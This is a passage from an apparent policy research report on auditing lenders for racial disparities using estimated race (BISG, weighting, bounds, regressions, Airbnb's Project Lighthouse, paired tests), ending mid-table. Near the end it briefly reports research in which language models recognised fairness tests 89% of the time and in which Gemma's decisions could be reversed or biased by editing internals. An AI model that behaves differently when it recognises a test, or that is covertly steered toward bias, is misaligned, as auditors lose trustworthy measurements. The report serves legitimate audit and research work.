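Neither the CFPB nor the House staff gave a count of white recipients, but the CFPB's mortgage test allows a rough guess. BISG gave 20,108 mortgage applicants less than a 10% chance of being white, and 2,114 of them, or 10.5%, had reported being white. Ally would pay 201,212 people automatically unless they opted out, and only about 930 did. If the same share of the 201,212 were white, that would be about 21,000 people. The real figure may well be lower, because the settlement used a stricter cut-off and a white borrower could qualify through an eligible co-borrower.

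A CFPB official, Rebecca Gelfond, told House staff that the final total of 235,319 loans "validated the proxy methodology we utilized". The total is weak validation because it depended on cut-offs that the CFPB chose while trying to spend the whole fund, and on how many people returned a form.

### Criticism and the CFPB's reply

The committee's Republican chairman, Jeb Hensarling, called for the payments to stop until someone had verified the recipients' eligibility, according to Goodwin's *House Republicans Level Another Blow at CFPB's Auto-Lending Policies* (2016). Gelfond had told Hensarling's staff that the CFPB and the Justice Department considered and rejected a perjury warning. She said the CFPB was "not in a position to question self-identification of race". That is a fair reason to accept the signed forms, but it does not address the larger problem of the automatic payments, which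 people received without having to identify their race.

The lending industry disputed the race estimates. The American Financial Services Association (AFSA), a lenders' trade group, commissioned a study by Arthur Baines and Marsha Courchane (2014) of the consultancy Charles River Associates. Using mortgage data, they found that BISG overestimated the Black share of applicants by 41%, putting it at 11% when it was 7.8%. They also argued that legitimate business factors and errors in estimated race largely explained the differences in markup.

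In draft talking points, the CFPB replied that mortgage applicants are unrepresentative, so the overestimate might be smaller or absent for car loans. Critics answered that car buyers are unrepresentative too, because 19% of Black households had no vehicle, compared with 6.8% of white households. Neither side knew the race of Ally's customers. Overcounting Black borrowers does not by itself inflate the measured gap in markup.

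House staff also found that CFPB officials knew of commercial methods that were probably better at identifying individuals' race. The officials preferred public data because lenders could run the same test on themselves. That was reasonable for encouraging lenders to monitor their own loans, but harder to defend when the same estimates were used to decide who got paid.

A different criticism would apply even if the agencies had known everyone's race. The House staff imagined two dealers with 100 customers each. The first has 80 Hispanic and 20 white customers and marks up every loan by 2.5 points, while the second has 20 Hispanic and 80 white customers and adds no markup. Each dealer charges all its customers the same markup, but across both dealers Hispanic borrowers pay an average of 2 points and white borrowers 0.5.

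CFPB records on three other lenders suggest how much such factors could matter. Controlling for the dealer reduced the gaps by 0.01 to 0.08 percentage points. Controlling for credit tier, loan length and whether the car was new cut them by about half for Black and Hispanic borrowers, but not for Asian borrowers. Controlling for credit risk is disputable because the buy rate already reflects it. The agencies considered other factors Ally proposed but decided Ally had not shown a legitimate business need for them.

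Ally flagged 21 dealers in its own review and, after comparing similar customers, found possible disparities at only two. The review could have missed others, because Ally bought an average of fewer than 70 of the loans in the study from each dealer that year, which is often too few to detect a gap of 0.2 or 0.3 points.

Some Democrats also objected. Members of both parties wrote to the CFPB asking for its method, which it published in September 2014, nine months after the settlement. The Washington Times (2015) reported that large numbers of Democrats had joined a vote to rescind the CFPB's guidance on car loans, and Congress repealed the guidance in 2018. When a later study using BISG also found racial disparities in car loans, AFSA objected in *Disparities in Indirect Auto Loans* (2023) that such estimates can be flawed.

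### Does any rule require companies to estimate race?

The CFPB said in its 2014 paper that it did not require lenders to use BISG or any other particular method, but a settlement can require one company to use a specific method. The order against Ally required it to check its whole portfolio for disparities quarterly and annually, using the agencies' method, and to repay borrowers if the annual gap reached an agreed level. Ally could avoid most of these duties by ending dealers' discretion over the markup.

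Insurance regulators have moved closer to a general requirement to estimate race. A 2021 Colorado law, SB21-169, restricts insurers' use of outside consumer data and algorithms that lead to unfair discrimination. A 2023 draft testing rule would have life insurers estimate applicants' race with BIFSG and look for gaps in approvals and premiums. Xin and colleagues described Colorado's testing framework as a draft in March 2026, so it did not yet bind insurers. They list New York's Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 among the measures under which insurers might infer race. New York City, by contrast, does not allow audits of hiring tools to use inferred race.

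It is unclear whether federal agencies still use BISG in 2026. The web page for the CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* describes BISG as the method the agency "currently" uses, but that wording dates from 2014. An April 2025 CFPB memo ruled out bias cases based only on statistics, and the 2026 changes to Regulation B removed the effects test, so the agency is unlikely to bring a case like Ally's today. Examiners could still use BISG to look for disparate treatment, such as by checking whether loan officers charge Black borrowers more than white borrowers with the same credit score.

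## How wrong can an audit based on estimated race be?

An audit based on estimated race can report a gap in approval rates that is far too large, far too small or in the wrong direction. Knowing how often the method guesses race correctly isn't enough to tell which, because the error also depends on whether the lender mostly approved or rejected the people whose race it guesses wrong.

### Errors about people and errors about groups

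Suppose 100 white people and 100 Black people apply for loans, and the lender approves 70 of the white applicants and 30 of the Black ones. The true gap in approval rates is 40 percentage points. An auditor who estimates race mislabels 30 people in each group, so 70% of the guesses are right. The gap the auditor measures depends on which applicants were mislabeled.

| Whom the auditor mislabels | Approval rate, labelled white | Approval rate, labelled Black | Measured gap |
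|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| 30 of each group, at random | 58% | 42% | 16 points |
| 30 approved Black and 30 rejected white applicants | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 30 rejected Black and 30 approved white applicants | 40% | 60% | −20 points |

Random errors in estimated race shrink the measured approval gap because each labelled group mixes people from both actual groups. Errors related to approval can widen the measured gap or even reverse it.

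More accurate figures for each racial group do not always produce a more accurate measure of the gap between groups. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) studied the effect of delays in recording patients' race in health records, and tested whether estimates based on names and addresses could replace the missing answers. The estimates significantly reduced the average error in the rate of each condition, test or procedure within racial groups. But the error in the gaps between groups fell significantly for only three outcomes: diabetes diagnoses, electrocardiograms and a blood-sugar test.

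### Why weighting and cut-offs give different answers

In lending, errors in estimated race are seldom random, because BISG relies partly on address and richer neighbourhoods tend to have both more white residents and higher approval rates. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, worked out the resulting error for both weighting and cut-offs. With weighting, the error in a group's approval rate, in a large sample, is:

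weighted estimate − true rate = −E[Cov(1(A = a), Y | Z)] ÷ P(A = a)

Here A is race, Y is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, and Z is the information used to estimate race, such as surname and address. The term 1(A = a) equals 1 for members of group a and 0 for everyone else. The covariance Cov is positive if members of the group are approved more often than other applicants with the same Z, and negative if they are approved less often. E averages this covariance over all applicants, and P(A = a) is the group's share of applicants.

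Because of the minus sign, weighting underestimates the approval rate of a group that is approved more often than other applicants with the same names and addresses, and overestimates the rate of a group that is approved less often. If white applicants are approved more often than their Black neighbours, weighting underestimates the gap. If approval doesn't depend on race among people with the same Z, weighting gives the right answer, even when the groups' overall approval rates are far apart.

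In a simple example, two neighbourhoods have 100 applicants each. The richer one has 70 white and 30 Black applicants, and the poorer one has 30 white and 70 Black. An auditor who knows only where people live and uses a 50% cut-off labels everyone in the richer area white and everyone in the poorer area Black. The first two rows below adapt examples from Chen and colleagues, and the third reverses the advantage in the second.

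| Approval rates in the richer area | Approval rates in the poorer area | True gap | Gap using cut-off | Gap using weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White 100%, Black 100% | White 0%, Black 0% | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| White 70%, Black 80% | White 20%, Black 30% | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| White 80%, Black 70% | White 30%, Black 20% | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

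In the third row, the covariance for white applicants is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.021 in each area. Dividing by their 50% share of all applicants gives an error of 4.2 points. Weighting therefore puts the white approval rate at 60.8% when it is 65%, and the Black rate at 39.2% when it is 35%. This happens because weighting assigns Black applicants 30% of the approvals in the richer area, although they received fewer.

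Differences between areas are a second source of error in cut-offs. The Black applicants they identify live mostly in heavily Black areas, where approval rates tend to be lower. Cut-offs drop Black applicants from mixed or mostly white areas, or count them as white. This makes the measured gap too large, often by enough to outweigh any opposite error from differences between neighbours.

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that included applicants' reported race. The public data omit names, so the researchers estimated race from the census tract alone. Cut-offs overstated the approval gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them. Most people lived in tracts where white applicants had a higher approval rate than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, as in the third row of the table.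 For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, who live in more mixed areas, weighting gave estimates that were only slightly too low, and cut-offs could be wrong in either direction.

Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63% and made the overstatement worse. But a low cut-off is not a safe remedy, because its smaller error came from two larger errors that happened to offset each other in these data and may not do so at another lender. Adding surnames would change the size of all these errors, so the mortgage results are better evidence of the errors' direction than of their size in a BISG audit.

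Weighting has an advantage when an audit tests an automated model that follows a fixed rule, because two applicants with identical inputs get the same decision whatever their race. An auditor who estimated race from all of the model's inputs would therefore meet the condition for weighting to be correct. But the auditor would need a table showing how race varies with every combination of those inputs, such as income and credit score, which the Census surname and area tables do not provide.

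### How much do the data leave open?

The covariance in the formula depends on how race and approval are related among people with the same name and address. A lender without race data cannot observe this, because its files link names and addresses to decisions and Census tables link names and addresses to race, but neither source links race to decisions. Kallus and colleagues proved that collecting more data of these two kinds does not solve the problem. Unless names and addresses perfectly predict either race or decisions, several sizes of racial gap in approval will fit the data equally well.

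Suppose that an area has 150 Black and 350 white applicants, and the lender approves 250 of the 500. All 250 approvals could have gone to white applicants, so the number of Black approvals could be zero. It could also be 150, with the other 100 going to white applicants. In general, with N applicants, of whom B are Black and Y are approved:

larger of 0 and (B + Y − N) ≤ Black approvals ≤ smaller of B and Y

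The approval rates could be anywhere from 71% for white applicants and zero for Black applicants to 29% for white applicants and 100% for Black applicants. Weighting would give 75 Black approvals and a gap of zero, which is one of 151 possibilities and is correct only if race made no difference within the area.

More information or stronger assumptions narrow the range:

| What the auditor adds | Possible Black approvals | Possible gap, white minus Black |
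|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 150 | −71 to +71 points |
| The race of 50 Black applicants, of whom the lender approved 20 | 20 to 120 | −43 to +52 points |
| Separate totals for two neighbourhoods | 0 to 60 | +14 to +71 points |
| An assumption that the lender does not approve Black applicants at a higher rate | 0 to 75 | 0 to +71 points |
| An assumption that race makes no difference within the area | 75 | 0 |

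In the third row, the lender approved 50 of 250 applicants in a neighbourhood with 140 Black and 110 white applicants, and 200 of 250 in one with 10 Black and 240 white applicants. At most 50 Black applicants in the first neighbourhood and 10 in the second could have got loans, so the auditor can be sure that the gap favours white applicants, but not how large it is. Adding surnames can also help by dividing applicants into groups that are mostly of one race.

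The range also narrows when the decision is easy to predict. If the lender had approved 490 of the 500, at least 140 of the Black applicants must have got loans, and the gap would be between −3 and +7 points.

Kallus and colleagues also consider a milder assumption, that the link between race and outcomes changes only gradually between applicants with similar proxy information, such as similar incomes. An auditor cannot confirm this from the data and has to justify it using knowledge of the market.

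They calculated the ranges for a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications from people earning up to $100,000, using county, income or both to estimate race. Every range contained the true gap, but all were wide and included zero. Adding income to county barely narrowed them. Counties are much larger than the areas BISG uses, and the data had no surnames, so a BISG audit should be able to produce narrower ranges. In a separate study of 4,891 patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, genetic markers predicted both race and the right dose well. The ranges were narrow enough to show that, among patients who needed a high dose, a dosing formula was less likely to identify those who were Asian.

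These ranges account for the lack of data linking race to decisions, but not for errors in the race estimates. They are valid only if the estimated racial mix for each name and address is right for the lender's applicants, who may differ from the residents in Census tables.

### What happens in a regression?

Auditors often use a regression, which estimates the difference between groups after accounting for factors such as age. Xin and colleagues studied what happens when the auditor labels each person with their most likely race and treats that label as fact. They linked 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had reported their race, to average car-insurance premiums for their zip code, age group and sex. The premiums were for a standard driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord. The estimated race labels came from BIFSG, the version of BISG that adds first names.

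Their derivation starts from the people who end up under each label. With no other factors in the regression and random variation set aside, the average for labelled group j is:

estimated average for j = Σ [n(k→j) × true average for k] ÷ number labelled j

Here n(k→j) is the number of people who truly belong to group k and receive label j, and Σ sums over all groups, including j. Each estimate therefore mixes the true averages of the people from each group who received that label.

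Of the 379,681 voters labelled Black, 74% were Black and 22% were white. Another 140,072 Black voters were labelled white. Black voters' true average premium was $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. Mislabelling would put the average for people labelled Black only $2.08 above the true white average and the average for people labelled white $0.37 above it, so the measured gap would be $1.71.

| Group compared with white voters | Gap using reported race | Gap expected from mixing alone | Gap using estimated race |
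|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

The actual regression on estimated race erred the other way, overstating the Black gap by 29%. BIFSG tends to label people according to who else lives nearby. For every 100 Black voters a zip code had above its proportional share, the number of people labelled Black minus the true number rose by about 22. Those zip codes also had higher premiums than race alone predicted, so the labels picked up some of the effect of location.

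With controls for age and sex, the estimated gap for Black voters was still too large, at $3.26 instead of $2.55. Adding controls for each zip code's income, poverty and unemployment reduced the estimated gap to $2.27 and the true gap to $1.74, so the estimate was still about 30% too high. For Hispanic and Asian voters, the estimates with controls were close to the true gaps.

Xin and colleagues emphasise that mislabelling shrinks measured gaps by moving other groups' results toward the majority group's. They prove that the overall spread between groups shrinks if each group keeps its total size and the errors between any two groups balance. North Carolina only roughly meets these conditions, because 140,072 Black voters were labelled white and only 82,036 white voters were labelled Black. The proof also covers only the error from mixing groups together, and the other source of error was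 large enough to reverse the result for Black voters.

In the insurance data, everyone of the same age group and sex in a zip code has the same premium, whatever their race, so location probably matters more than it would in most lending. This resembles the first row of the two-neighbourhood table, where labels overstate the gap and weighting measures it correctly. A lender sets terms for individuals, so its audit could easily understate the gap instead.

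### Can a different method remove the error?

Auditors can also put the race probabilities into the regression, as the agencies did in the Ally case. This avoids labelling anyone, but it generally gives a different answer from a weighted average because its assumption is nearly the opposite. Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025) compare the two methods in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*. Weighting is correct if race is unrelated to approval among applicants with the same name and address, whereas the regression is correct if name and address are unrelated to approval among applicants of the same race.

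Using addresses is likely to violate the regression's assumption because they reflect income and wealth. In the first row of the two-neighbourhood example, the regression would give an impossible gap of 250 points. Fisher and colleagues discuss a simulation by Pace in which the regression worked when a fee depended directly on race, but was materially wrong when the fee depended on neighbourhood income. They therefore propose using surname alone and adjusting the race probabilities for applicants' incomes.

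In a test on partly simulated data based on 2023 mortgage applications in Los Angeles, a new method combined with better race probabilities reduced the typical error in the Black–white adverse impact ratio to 2.2 percentage points, from 10.6 with ordinary weighting. The test doesn't show how much the method and the better probabilities each contributed. Because public mortgage data lack surnames, it is also weak evidence on whether surnames are unrelated to approval among applicants of the same race.

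*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) proposes a method called BIRDiE, which uses both surname and address. It assumes only that surname is unrelated to approval among people of the same race in the same place, so both race and neighbourhood can affect approval. That assumption could still fail within broad racial categories. Vietnamese and Indian surnames both suggest that an applicant is Asian, for example, but if the two groups differ in average income, surname predicts approval even after accounting for race and address.

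All of these methods need accurate race probabilities and a correct assumption about approvals. An auditor without race data usually cannot check that assumption.

### Recent comparisons with known race

Most recent tests compare estimated race with voters' own answers, so they measure errors in classifying people better than errors in measuring lending gaps. Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor (2025), in *STRATA*, tested several methods on 981,288 voters in Florida, Georgia and North Carolina. Of the non-white voters it could score, BISG labelled 28.0% as white, compared with 17.8% for their own machine-learning model. They first reported a 41.8% error for BISG but withdrew that figure because it came from a different experiment. They also cite research by Argyle and Barber showing that BISG often misclassifies minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as white. If those people are more likely to get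 loans, the errors resemble the third row of the first table, where the gap looks too large.

*ℓBISG* (2026) checks both race estimates and disparity estimates against the self-reported race of voters in Florida and North Carolina. It found that a version of BISG that does not need a table of surnames by race performed as well as the standard one. The disparity estimates use BIRDiE, and good results for voters would not show that its assumption holds for loan applicants.

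Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023) ran the closest test to the lending problem in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*. They studied about 12,000 small-business owners who applied for loans through Lendio, an online marketplace, between 2017 and 2019. Lendio's data did not include race, so they used software and human review to classify owners' race from their LinkedIn photographs. The approval gap between non-Black and Black applicants was 2.3 percentage points using the photographs but 1.3 using BISG, which understated the gap by 43%.

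Photographs were an imperfect guide to applicants' self-identified race, but a much better one than BISG. Among about 28,000 recipients of pandemic relief loans, the correlation with self-identified Black race was 0.87 for photographs and 0.52 for BISG. The sample covers only owners whose LinkedIn profiles the researchers could match, so the 43% may not apply to other borrowers. Fisher and colleagues describe the BISG figure as a weighted estimate, which would make its direction consistent with the mortgage results.

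Greenwald and colleagues also suggest that audits can affect lending decisions. A lender that expects regulators to use BISG can reduce its measured racial gap in approvals by approving more applicants whom BISG rates as likely to be Black based on their names and addresses, including some who are white. The measured gap then falls faster than the real one. The paper's results fit this explanation but do not prove that lenders did it deliberately. The size and direction of the error also varied considerably between lenders, and BISG tended to make traditional lenders look better than they were. A regulator that ranked lenders by their BISG results could therefore investigate the wrong ones.

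### What can an auditor defensibly report?

Estimated race cannot support a result as precise as a single figure, such as an adverse impact ratio of 0.83. An auditor can first report the range of gaps that the data allow without further assumptions. If the range excludes zero, as in the example with two neighbourhoods, the auditor can state the direction of the gap with some confidence, provided the race probabilities suit the lender's applicants. If the range includes zero, any firmer conclusion depends on an assumption, which the auditor should state.

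A sensitivity analysis shows how much that assumption matters. For two groups, the formula from Chen and colleagues can be rearranged as:

true gap = weighted gap + u × g

Here g is the average difference in approval rates between white and Black applicants with the same name and address information, weighted toward racially mixed places and surnames. The share of the variation in race that the estimates don't explain is u, which is 0 if the estimates are perfect and 1 if they are useless. If the probabilities are accurate on average, u is 1 minus the square of the correlation between estimated and actual race. The CFPB's correlation of 0.70 for Black mortgage applicants would make u about 0.5.

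Suppose the weighted gap is 5 points. If the lender approves white applicants 4 points more often than Black applicants with the same names and addresses, the true gap is about 7 points. If it approves the Black applicants 4 points more often, the true gap is about 3 points. The auditor cannot observe this difference, but can report the gap for a plausible range of differences and explain why that range was chosen. Mortgage data, which include both race and decisions, can give some guidance on the range, although other loans may differ.

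An audit is more useful if it also reports how small an error would change its conclusion. In the area with 500 applicants, weighting gives 75 Black approvals and an adverse impact ratio of 1. If the true number were 63, only 12 fewer, the ratio would be 0.79, just below the 80% rule's threshold. An auditor who uses cut-offs should show the result at several of them, since choosing one after seeing the results could produce almost any conclusion.

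Estimated race is most useful as a signal for closer review. Xin and colleagues recommend treating tests based on it as diagnostic rather than definitive. Greenwald and colleagues note that federal examiners who lack information about risk do not expect equal approval rates, but treat a wider gap as a reason to investigate. A reviewer can then compare the files of similar applicants or examine how staff override the model.

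If white applicants do better than Black applicants with the same names and addresses, as they did in most of the mortgage data, the true gap is at least as large as the weighted gap. An auditor who finds a weighted gap of 5 points could then report a gap of "at least 5 points", but could not use a weighted gap of 1 point to clear the lender.

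## Can a model be tested if the lender never holds race data?

The collection ban allows a lender to test a model for racial disparities in several ways without holding its own applicants' race data. A government body can match credit files to its own records of race, or an outside organisation can hold the race data and report results by group. The lender can also run invented applicants through the model, or test it on mortgage applicants, whose race lenders must record. Only the first two methods can measure disparities among the lender's own applicants, and they are the hardest to arrange.

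### Matching credit files to government records

In 2003 Congress told the Federal Reserve to study how credit scoring affected minorities and other protected groups. Credit files do not record race, so the Fed had to get that information elsewhere. It started with a random sample of 301,536 people in the files of TransUnion, one of the three national credit bureaus, as of June 2003. It obtained their updated files 18 months later to see who had fallen behind on payments.

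The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) describes a double-blind match. TransUnion sent names and Social Security numbers to the Social Security Administration, which asks about race on the application form for a Social Security card. The agency gave the Fed each person's race, sex and date of birth, and TransUnion gave it the credit records, both without names. The agency never saw the credit records, TransUnion never saw anyone's race, and the Fed never learned who the people were.

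The match succeeded for almost 80% of the sample and for 90% of those with a credit score. Nearly 97% of the matched people had a race on file, although the question was voluntary. But about 40% had answered before 1981, when the form offered only "White", "Black" and "Other". The Fed used a statistical model to estimate which of them would have chosen Hispanic, Asian or Native American if the form had listed them. The study therefore relied partly on estimated race, though much less for comparing Black and white people than for the other groups.

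On a scale of 0 to 100, the average scores in the Federal Reserve's tables were 54.8 for Asian people, 54.0 for non-Hispanic white people, 38.2 for Hispanic people and 25.6 for Black people. About 30% of Black people were in the lowest tenth of scores, compared with 8% of white people.

The Fed also tested whether the inputs to a credit score act as proxies for race. Its staff built their own scoring model, then re-estimated it using people of a single race. Race cannot help predict default within such a sample, so an input that was useful only as a proxy for race should lose its weight. Scores barely changed, and the Fed concluded that the inputs were not proxies for race. When staff ran the same test for age, they found that the length of a person's credit history was a partial proxy.

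Both results can be true, because a model can produce a large racial gap from inputs that predict default equally well within each race. The study also found that Black borrowers fell seriously behind more often than other borrowers with similar scores. It lacked data on wealth, education and employment, so it could not fully explain the differences. The proxy result applies to a model that the Fed built from 2003 credit files, and a lender's machine-learning model with other inputs could behave differently.

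The report took until August 2007. Bogen and colleagues write that it would not have been possible without significant government time and resources.

A much larger later study, by Bakker and colleagues (2026), covers more than 25 million people. For most of them, race was reported on a census form, either by the person or by a household member. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people fell at least 90 days behind on a debt over the next four years, compared with 47% of white people. VantageScore, the company that produces the score, had found no such difference when it estimated race from zip codes. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that result and traced the disagreement mainly to the zip-code estimates.

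The collection ban does not prevent this kind of study, because no lender asks applicants their race. But a lender cannot require a government agency to match its files. Both studies tested national credit scores, which are only one input to many lenders' models, so neither could show whether a particular lender's model treats its own applicants fairly.

### Leaving the race data with someone else

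A lender could instead let an outside organisation hold the race data. Airbnb, the home-rental company, built a system like this to find out whether hosts turned away Black guests more often. It launched Project Lighthouse in 2020, and Basu, Berman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data*, set out the procedure:

1. Airbnb counts how many of each US guest's booking requests hosts accepted and rejected.
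2. It blurs the counts until each guest's record is identical to those of at least a few others. To do this, it averages similar records and removes unusual ones.
3. It gives each record a random number and discards the link to the guest's account.
4. It puts the random numbers in a second file with the guests' first names and profile photos. It encrypts this file so that only an outside research partner can open it.
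5. People at the partner organisation look at each name and photo and record the race they perceive. They send back only the random numbers and the race labels.
6. Airbnb joins the labels to the blurred counts. If everyone in a set of identical records has the same label, it changes one at random, so that someone who recognises a guest's record cannot be certain of the label.
7. It deletes the random numbers and the partner's files, and compares acceptance rates. It deletes the remaining data after 30 days.

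The table follows the paper's example, in which each record must match at least one other.

| Guest | Accepted, rejected | After blurring | Partner's label | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1.5 | White | White |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 1.5 | White | Black |
| 3 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | White | White |
| 4 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | Black | Black |
| 5 | 11, 1 | Removed | None | None |

With only four guests left, the privacy step erases the gap in acceptance rates. By the partner's labels, hosts accepted 50% of white guests' requests and 67% of the Black guest's, but with the final labels both rates are 55%. The privacy step does less damage in a large sample. Basu and colleagues simulated experiments with 150,000 to 600,000 requests to see how small a change in the gap Airbnb could reliably detect. Requiring sets of 5 or 10 identical records raised the smallest detectable change by up to 0.25 percentage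 points, and requiring sets of 100 raised it by 0.25 to 0.5 points.

The first results used a random sample of 750,000 requests from 2021, according to Fortune's *airbnb discrimination study finds evidence of racial bias* (2022). Guests whom the partner perceived as Black succeeded in booking 91.4% of the time, compared with 94.1% for guests perceived as white. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) reports rates of 94.8% and 96.2% for 2023, which narrowed the gap from 2.7 points to 1.4. Airbnb attributes the improvement partly to letting more guests book without a host's approval and making pending requests more prominent to hosts, but the published figures do not separate the effect of these changes from other causes. Requests from guests perceived as Black still failed 37% more often than those from guests perceived as white in 2023, down from 46% in 2021.

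A lender that copied Project Lighthouse would separate its staff from race data more than the Section 1071 firewall does. On the narrow reading of the ban, it could do so lawfully, because the partner infers race and nobody asks applicants about it. But many lenders have no photos of their applicants, and demanding photos to learn applicants' race would come close to asking. Airbnb had tested BISG and found it too inaccurate for this purpose. Perceived race is also a better measure for Airbnb than for a lender. A host may react to a guest's name or photo, but a credit model usually uses neither, and a lender would want to know how the model affects people who identify as Black.

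Airbnb still receives individual records, although it cannot easily tell whose they are. Secure computation can give a lender group totals without individual records. Suppose each applicant answers 1 if Black and 0 if not. The applicant's device splits the answer into two random-looking numbers that add up to it, so 1 might become 738 and −737, and sends one to each of two independent organisations. The lender tells both organisations which applications it approved, and each adds up its numbers for those applications and returns the total. The lender adds the two totals to get the number of approved Black applicants. Neither organisation learns anyone's race unless they collude, but both must refuse requests for very small groups, since a total for one applicant would reveal that person's answer.

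Bogen and colleagues cite two proposals, by Veale and Binns and by Kilbertus and colleagues, for dealing with missing race data without collecting or revealing it, but these methods do not settle who may ask applicants their race. If the lender's own application page asks, the lender appears to be inquiring even if it never sees the answer, so it would need an exception such as the one for self-tests. An organisation that already held race data for another reason could avoid this problem.

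### Invented applicants

Paired tests don't require data on anyone's race. The tester writes applications that are identical except for a signal of race, such as the applicant's name, and compares the model's decisions. Economists have long used the same design to study employers, sending out matching résumés under different names.

Paired tests that change an applicant's name are of little use for a conventional scoring formula. If the formula does not use names, changing the name cannot change the score, so the measured gap will always be zero. These tests are more useful for language models, whose output can be affected by anything in the text they receive.

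*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) used six versions of each of 1,000 real mortgage applications, one for each combination of two races and three credit scores. It asked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) gave 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications to Gemma 3, a smaller Google model. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models on lending, hiring and medical triage.

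| Experiment | Signal of race | Size | Result for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues | Race stated | 6,000 decisions | Approval 8.5 points lower; interest rate 0.35 points higher |
| Bowen and colleagues | Name | 6,000 decisions | Approval 1.3 points lower; interest rate 0.10 points higher |
| Bowen and colleagues | City | 6,000 decisions | No significant gap in approval; interest rate 0.06 points higher |
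| Tripathy and Buckmann | Name | 1,500 pairs | No gap in approval |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Name | 40,726 requests across three fields | No significant gap after correcting for the number of comparisons |

Lenders should be able to avoid the 8.5-point gap, since they have no reason to tell a model the applicant's race. The smaller effects of names and cities, which Bowen and colleagues reported in slides from January 2026, are closer to what would occur in a working system. Adding an instruction to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap when race was stated and cut the interest-rate gap by 60%. A lender therefore needs to test the exact prompt it will use as well as the model. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, racial gaps in interest rates were also generally smaller when the prompt included more details of the loan.

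The experiments used different prompts and applications, so they don't establish that newer models have solved the problem. A test with one set of names also may not reveal how a model reacts to other cues. Tonneau and colleagues ran 14.8 million prompts and found that the size and even the direction of measured bias depended on which cue they used to signal a group, according to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026).

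The form of the test also matters. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four applications that were identical except for the names, the models ranked them equally every time. When asked afterward what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The researchers therefore also mixed the names among applications of differing quality, which made the purpose much harder to spot. They still found no significant racial gap, but their ranking test for loans could have missed a small one. Models also favoured whichever candidate was listed first, and this effect was about as large as the largest demographic effect in the rankings.

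One of their own checks at first appeared to show a large penalty for Black names. The penalty almost disappeared once they noticed that they had attached the Black and white names to different applications. Anyone running a paired test has to make sure the applications in each pair match.

Tripathy and Buckmann found that Gemma approved applicants with Black and white names at the same rate, but its internal calculations still differed by name, and the difference grew through most of the model's layers. By amplifying this difference at certain layers, they could reverse nearly all of the decisions they targeted. They could also make the model consistently biased by adjusting fewer than 6,000 of its billions of settings. A lender should therefore repeat the test after retraining the model or changing its prompt, although these results do not show that the original model treated anyone unfairly.

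Applicants can also be treated differently before the credit decision. *MortarBench* (2026) added transfers from named people to an applicant's bank statement to test AI agents that process mortgage paperwork. The agents classified 15.7% of transfers from people with English names as foreign. The rate for non-English names was on average 58.3 percentage points higher, and a redesigned agent reduced that gap to 33.1 points. Testing only the final approval decision would not show where such a difference began.

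### What stays the same in a paired test

Because a paired test gives both applicants the same income and credit history, it cannot detect a disparity that comes from differences in those factors. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a credit score above 660. Bakker and colleagues put the median score at 743 for white Americans and 604 for Black Americans, so the rule would approve the typical white person and reject the typical Black person. A paired test would measure no gap, because an applicant with a score of 604 is rejected under either name and one with 743 is approved under either name.

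In mortgage lending, a paired test seems to leave out most of the racial gap in denials. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* finds that observable risk factors explain all but 1 to 2 percentage points of that gap. A paired test cannot show whether a lender needs each of those factors or could use a less discriminatory alternative.

The collection ban doesn't prevent a lender from testing a model with invented applicants, because the lender doesn't ask any real applicant's race. The self-test privilege could also cover the results, because the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.15* extends the privilege to fictitious loan applications that testers submit for processing.

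### Carrying results over from mortgages

A bank that makes both mortgages and personal loans already has race data on its mortgage applicants. It could run its personal-loan model on their files and compare approval rates by race. The bank would not have to ask applicants anything new, so it would not breach the collection ban. Unlike a paired test, this comparison captures disparities that arise from income and credit history. A lender with no mortgage business would have to find suitable data elsewhere. Bowen and colleagues had to match public mortgage data to records from Freddie Mac, a company that buys mortgages, to get borrowers' actual credit scores.

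The result applies to personal loans only if the people who apply for them resemble mortgage applicants. Mortgage applicants tend to have better credit than the general population, and the racial gap among them is smaller. Bakker and colleagues cite a study by Fuster and colleagues in which white and Black mortgage borrowers had median scores of 774 and 744, a gap of 30 points. The gap between the national medians is 139 points. The two gaps are based on different brands of credit score, but Bakker and colleagues also found a smaller gap among mortgage holders in their own data. A model with a cut-off at 700 could look nearly neutral on mortgage applicants and still reject a much larger share of Black than white credit card applicants.

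The bank can partly correct for this by using credit scores. It can work out from the mortgage files what share of people at each score are Black, then apply those shares to its personal-loan applicants, whose scores it knows. In the invented example below, the model approves everyone with a high score and nobody with a low one.

| | Black share, high scores | Black share, low scores | Black approval rate | White approval rate | Adverse impact ratio |
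|---|---|---|---|---|---|
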